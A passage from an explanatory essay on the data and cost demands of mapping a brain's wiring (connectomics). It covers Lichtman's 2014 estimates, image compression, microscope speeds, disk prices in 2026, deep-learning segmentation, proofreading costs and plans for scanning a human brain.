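If a compressed copy or a graph is enough for tracing, a laboratory could delete the original images and save nearly all of the storage. In 2014, Lichtman and his co-authors argued against this because a graph made for one study may leave out what another needs, and the field had not agreed on what a graph should contain. Their example was glia, the brain's supporting cells. Someone interested only in wiring could leave them out, and someone studying how glia wrap around synapses would then have to go back to the images. Biologists have since used the public datasets to study blood vessels, which no wiring diagram would include.

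Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the first whole-brain maps. They think researchers should keep enough raw data to show the sacs of chemicals and other small structures inside cells, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful computer model of a brain would need.

Yang and colleagues offer a compromise. They compress all the images 1,024-fold and run a program on the result to find structures of interest, such as mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. They then cut those regions out of the original images and store them, at or near full quality, beside the compressed copy. This works well for structures researchers already know they want. But a detection program can only find what someone has trained it to find, so the method does little to address the 2014 argument, which was about details whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

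Keeping the sections on Lichtman's tape may be a better safeguard than keeping all the uncompressed data, since researchers could image a region again if the compressed copy proved inadequate. Laboratories that shave the block away can't image it again, so they have more reason to keep the uncompressed data.

### Describing and understanding

All these methods make the data smaller, but Lichtman doubts that smaller data would make a brain easier to understand. He told Carroll that understanding something means having a shorthand for it that lets you do without the details. There may be no such shorthand for a brain: "There is no simplification. If there were, the brains would've been simpler." He believes researchers can describe a brain in enormous detail, and that this may be the best they can do. He compares the brain to New York City, where too much happens at once for anyone to claim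 to understand it. In Nautilus, a colleague asked him whether we would ever have a holistic understanding of the brain, and he said no.

Lichtman does expect certain patterns of connection to recur, and he thinks scientists might one day learn how an experience turns into wiring. But each person's memories are unique, and he sees no way to compress those. The 2014 article was more hopeful. Since a complete human cortex was out of reach, he and his co-authors hoped that smaller pieces would be regular enough to reveal how the whole is organised.

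Other neuroscientists think the size of the data gives a false impression of complexity. One contribution to *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* contrasts the zettabytes that connectomics seems to need with the genome, which holds about one gigabyte and is enough to build the entire animal. It cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's principle that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that produced it, and concludes that complete connectomes are probably "hugely redundant" and that researchers would do better to look for the rules by which a brain wires itself. Engert (2014), in *The Big Data Problem*, asks how maps of the brain can become knowledge. According to ScienceNordic's *Big data*, he believes neuroscientists could avoid the big data problem completely by focusing on small datasets that are rich in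 information.

The genome argument is persuasive about images, which clearly contain far more bytes than any plan for a brain, but it is weaker about wiring. A lifetime of experience also shapes an adult brain, and the senses supply a great deal of data that the genome doesn't contain. Chance adds more, as the worms with identical genes but different connections show. A connectome could therefore hold much more information than the genome, even if some of that information has no effect on behaviour.

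Better evidence for simplicity comes from the fruit fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* groups 131,811 neurons into 8,453 types, which makes the graph far easier to reason about. It also describes a successful model of much of the fly's visual system that used these types and needed only 734 adjustable numbers. It is uncertain whether this would work in a mammal. Lichtman told Carroll that much of a mammal's wiring must come from experience, and merging cells into types could erase differences that learning had produced.

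The roundworm case suggests that Lichtman also has a point about understanding. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reports that the worm's nervous system has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. At 64 bytes each, the connections would take up less than half a megabyte. Biologists have had the wiring diagram for decades, yet Lichtman told Carroll that even simulating the worm is a challenge, and that nobody really knows why most of its wires are there.

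Compressing the images can't settle this dispute. Images compress well because neighbouring pixels usually look alike and one stretch of membrane looks much like another. Photographs of a dictionary's pages would also shrink enormously, and typing out the text would save more space, but the reader would still need every definition. Lichtman's claim is about the brain's connections, which correspond to the definitions. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether a short set of rules could predict those connections, or at least the ones that matter for behaviour. They would need a graph of the connections to check the predictions against, and no one has yet made one for a whole mammalian brain.

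## Whether the data could be collected, stored and processed

In 2014, Lichtman and his co-authors also worked out what it would take to produce such a graph, from the first image to the finished wiring diagram. Twelve years later, imaging is still much slower than they hoped. Storage has become one of the smaller difficulties. Deep learning, which they had to rule out because it required too much computation, now does most of the tracing.

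### Imaging time

The laboratory's microscope was then collecting about one terabyte a day, or 16 images, each covering a square millimetre. A cubic millimetre needs 33,333 of those images, so imaging that volume would have taken nearly six years, and imaging a mouse's cortex more than 600.

That summer the manufacturer Carl Zeiss had delivered a microscope that scans tissue with many electron beams at once. The researchers expected it to collect 2.5 terabytes an hour and image a cubic millimetre in 800 hours, or 33 days. At that rate, a mouse cortex would take about a decade on one machine, or a year on ten. They concluded that mapping a small mammal's cortex would be a major undertaking but possible, and that a human cortex would have to wait for faster microscopes.

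Collins and colleagues report that a 61-beam microscope, which cost about $4 million, took 326 days to image the H01 sample. The finished dataset is 1.4 petabytes, which works out at about 180 gigabytes an hour, less than a tenth of the rate expected in 2014.

Much of the shortfall comes from the difference between peak and sustained speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest multibeam microscopes have 91 beams that each record about 40 million voxels a second, for a peak of 3.6 billion. They reach that speed only while scanning, which has to stop for moving the tissue, changing samples and maintenance. Over months of round-the-clock work, they average between 100 and 200 million voxels a second, or 3 to 6 per cent of the peak. H01's older machine averaged about 50 million by the same measure. The 2014 forecast works out at nearly 700 million, several times what even the newer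 machines sustain.

One remedy is to move the tissue less often. Collins and colleagues describe microscopes built by Zheng and colleagues that steer the beam across nine neighbouring patches before the stage moves, which removes eight of every nine movements. Zheng and colleagues project that four of these machines, running 65% of the time, would image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, close to the 33 days once expected of a single microscope. Part of the gain comes from using thicker sections, at 45 nanometres, which leaves fewer to image. Yin and colleagues had already imaged a cubic millimetre in six months, using an earlier system of six microscopes.

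| Source of the rate | Microscopes | Time for a cubic millimetre | Whole mouse brain on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtman's laboratory before the multibeam microscope | 1 | 5.7 years | 2,850 years |
| 2014 forecast for the multibeam microscope | 1 | 33 days | 46 years |
| Yin and colleagues | 6 | 6 months | 1,500 years |
| H01 | 1 | 326 days | 450 years |
| Zheng and colleagues (projected) | 4 | 37 days | 200 years |

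Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million would buy 200 of Zheng's microscopes, which could image a mouse brain in 0.69 years. They seem to have assumed that the microscopes run without stopping. At 65% uptime, the imaging would take about a year. Microscopes like H01's, bought with the same money, would take 17.5 years.

Cutting the tissue is faster than imaging it, as it was in 2014, but a project on this scale would need several cutting machines too. Collins and colleagues estimate that one existing tape-collecting machine would take 8.6 years to cut a mouse brain.

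### Storage

Lichtman and his co-authors wrote that an exabyte was far beyond any storage system of the day. By comparison, they said, Walmart's database, one of the largest in the world, held a few petabytes. Two petabytes filled a rack of disk drives, and they thought the data from a mouse brain would fill a dozen rooms.

By 2023, disk storage cost about $11 per terabyte, according to Collins and colleagues. At that price, an exabyte costs $11 million and a zettabyte $11 billion. They were encouraged that prices had fallen exponentially for decades, but prices have since risen steeply. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives $1,216 for a 30-terabyte data-centre disk in August 2026, or about $41 per terabyte, up from $495 for the disk a year earlier. The figures come from VDURA, a company that sells storage systems, but others have also reported large increases.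 Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported that disk prices had doubled because of demand from AI data centres. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, found a 20-terabyte home drive on sale for $549.99, two years after buying the same model for $249.99.

The largest buyers pay less. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of an earnings call by the disk maker Seagate, reports revenue of $4.23 billion and shipments of 220 exabytes for the quarter ending 2 October 2026. That is about $19 per terabyte, or less if some of the revenue came from other products. An exabyte therefore costs roughly $19 million to $41 million in late 2026, and a zettabyte $19 billion to $41 billion. Those prices exclude servers, electricity and backups. Zanichelli and colleagues would allow two to three times as much capacity for backups.

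Finding the disks may be harder than paying for them. Seagate has already promised most of its data-centre capacity into 2028, and 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that academics are struggling to find drives. Still, an exabyte is only about ten hours of Seagate's total output, while a zettabyte is nearly 14 months' worth.

In 2014, a zettabyte was close to all the information recorded in the world. Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. They cite a 2021 publication by the data company Statista, so the figure must be a forecast. If it is right, a zettabyte would fill a sixteenth of the world's storage, and the 2.5 zettabytes for a whole human brain would fill nearly a sixth.

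### Processing beside the microscope

Lichtman and his co-authors thought the best connection available between distant laboratories could carry 300 megabits a second. At that speed, the images of one cubic millimetre would take about 1.75 years to send. The new microscope was expected to produce data nearly 19 times faster than the connection could carry it, so the computers had to be next to the microscope.

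The researchers also wanted to process the images as they arrived. If the analysis ran ten times slower than the imaging, each cubic millimetre would take about a year, and a laboratory comparing ten samples would wait a decade. Any temporary storage smaller than the whole dataset would also eventually overflow.

Networks have become much faster since then, at least within a single building. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain in a year, with 10-nanometre voxels of two bytes each, would produce 600 terabits a second. Google has demonstrated 13 petabits a second inside a data centre, more than twenty times as much. An exabyte of mouse images spread over a year comes to only about 250 gigabits a second. But the advice from 2014 still holds, since Zanichelli and colleagues assume that the data centre is beside the microscopes, and Collins and colleagues also want each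 microscope connected directly to computers on site.

### Ten thousand instructions per pixel

Connectomics is harder than many other problems with huge datasets because it cannot rely on a sample. Lichtman and his co-authors contrasted it with studying how the age at which people start smoking affects how long they live. A researcher can survey a few thousand people, and the answer is a short list of numbers whether the country has a hundred thousand inhabitants or a billion. A wiring diagram lists every connection, so each extra cubic millimetre of tissue adds more neurons and synapses to it. Skipping a block of tissue would lose the connections inside it and break every axon that passes through. The amount of computing therefore has to grow at least as fast as the amount of image data.

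The work is easy to divide. Each processor can take its own small block of the images and exchange little information with the others, so doubling the number of processors cuts the time roughly in half. Lichtman and his co-authors proposed 500 processors with four cores each, running at 3.6 billion cycles a second. At one instruction per cycle for each core, that makes 7.2 trillion instructions a second. The microscope was expected to deliver 694 million pixels a second, which leaves about 10,000 instructions for each pixel. They thought the whole system would cost less than $1 million.

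Those 10,000 instructions had to cover everything from aligning the images to building the graph. Deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from examples that people have labelled, gave more accurate segmentation but needed about a million instructions per pixel. Using it to keep up with one microscope would have taken 50,000 processors and perhaps $100 million, and people would still have had to correct the results. Lichtman and his co-authors planned instead to process all the data with methods that needed less computation, and to use the more demanding ones only where the emerging diagram looked wrong, for example where a piece of axon was attached to nothing.

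Deep learning has since become the standard method. Jain and Lichtman call AI "a central and indispensable partner" in the field. They report that neural networks now trace neurons and detect synapses imperfectly, but accurately enough to greatly reduce manual work. Better hardware made this affordable. For H01, Google used thousands of its own chips designed for neural networks. Lichtman and his co-authors had correctly said that a larger computing budget was only a matter of money.

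### Correcting the errors

In 2014, automatic segmentation made about one mistake in every cubic micrometre of tissue, or a billion in a cubic millimetre. Each mistake either split one cell into pieces or merged two cells into one. Software now makes far fewer mistakes, but people still have to find and fix them, a step called proofreading.

Proofreading is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, takes about 40 hours in the MICrONS dataset. At $10 an hour, that costs $400. Proofreaders had fully checked only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in MICrONS, and about 100 of the 16,000 cells in H01.

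At $400 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $28 billion. This figure is rough because simpler cells take less time and axons that cross the whole brain take more. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves cite a total of more than $1 billion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 300,000 to a million person-years of work, which would take up more than 97% of the project's budget. At the same $10 an hour, that work would cost $6 billion to $20 billion.

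The cost of correcting errors is falling quickly. Collins and colleagues describe a program, RoboEM, that does this at one four-hundredth the cost of equally accurate human work. A newer system, PATHFINDER, sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. It joins fragments into many possible neurons, then uses a second network, which processes more of the surrounding tissue, to identify the plausible shapes. The 2014 plan similarly used the larger structure to catch local mistakes.

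| Cost for one mouse brain | Assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | 1 exabyte at $19 to $41 per terabyte | $19 million to $41 million |
| Imaging | 20 multibeam microscopes for four years | $160 million to $3.5 billion |
| Proofreading by hand | 70 million neurons at $400 | $28 billion |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER's gain | 84 times cheaper | $330 million |

The imaging row uses Zanichelli and colleagues' plan for 10-nanometre voxels. Its lower figure covers buying and maintaining the machines at the price of H01's microscope, and its higher figure uses the top hourly rate they give for running one. On these figures, error correction is the biggest constraint on mapping a mouse brain, as Collins and colleagues also conclude. If PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain, imaging could soon cost at least as much as error correction. Storage is the cheapest item either way.

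Money and machines may also be used for other projects. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make a complete fruit fly connectome. But The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he now wants to image many smaller samples for other researchers rather than find another "Mount Everest" to map.

### Plans for a human brain

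Researchers who hope to emulate a brain, by building a computer model that reproduces its internal workings, use these totals to judge what a human scan would require. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that storage and bandwidth need not prevent such a scan, given enough investment and 128-fold compression as the images are taken. That compression would cut the flow of data from 600 terabits a second to about 5. They estimate that the stored data would be between a petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on the compression. At 2026 prices, disks for 100 exabytes would cost $1.9 billion to $4.1 billion.

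That conclusion seems sound, but it covers only storing and moving the data. Mineault and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes. Scaling up Zheng's projection gives almost the same number. The one-year scan that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their bandwidth figures would therefore need about half a million microscopes.

Mineault and colleagues also estimate a total cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion, by scaling up an estimate for a mouse brain by volume. Proofreading accounts for more than 97% of the mouse budget, so nearly all of the total for a human brain is the cost of people's time. Disks for 2.5 zettabytes would cost about $100 billion at the higher 2026 price, at most half a per cent of the total. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether Lichtman's zettabyte is affordable. Cutting the cost of proofreading 84-fold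 would reduce the total to between $0.8 trillion and $2.5 trillion, which is still far more than anyone is likely to spend.

Mineault and colleagues see more promise in light microscopy. Their preferred method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up under a microscope as a colour code. Software could then match two pieces of the same axon even if it couldn't trace the path between them. They cite an estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 million, after $10 million for equipment, and think mapping a human brain could cost less than $1 billion within ten years. Nobody has yet shown that the proteins can label nearly every neuron, including its thinnest branches.

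The method would also produce much more data. The mouse estimate is based on imaging each point about 100 times to read its code. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year human scan in 30 colours would produce 18 petabits a second, more than the 13 petabits a second that Google has demonstrated. If colour codes solve the problem of error correction, data volume could again become a serious limit, and such a scan would depend on compression.
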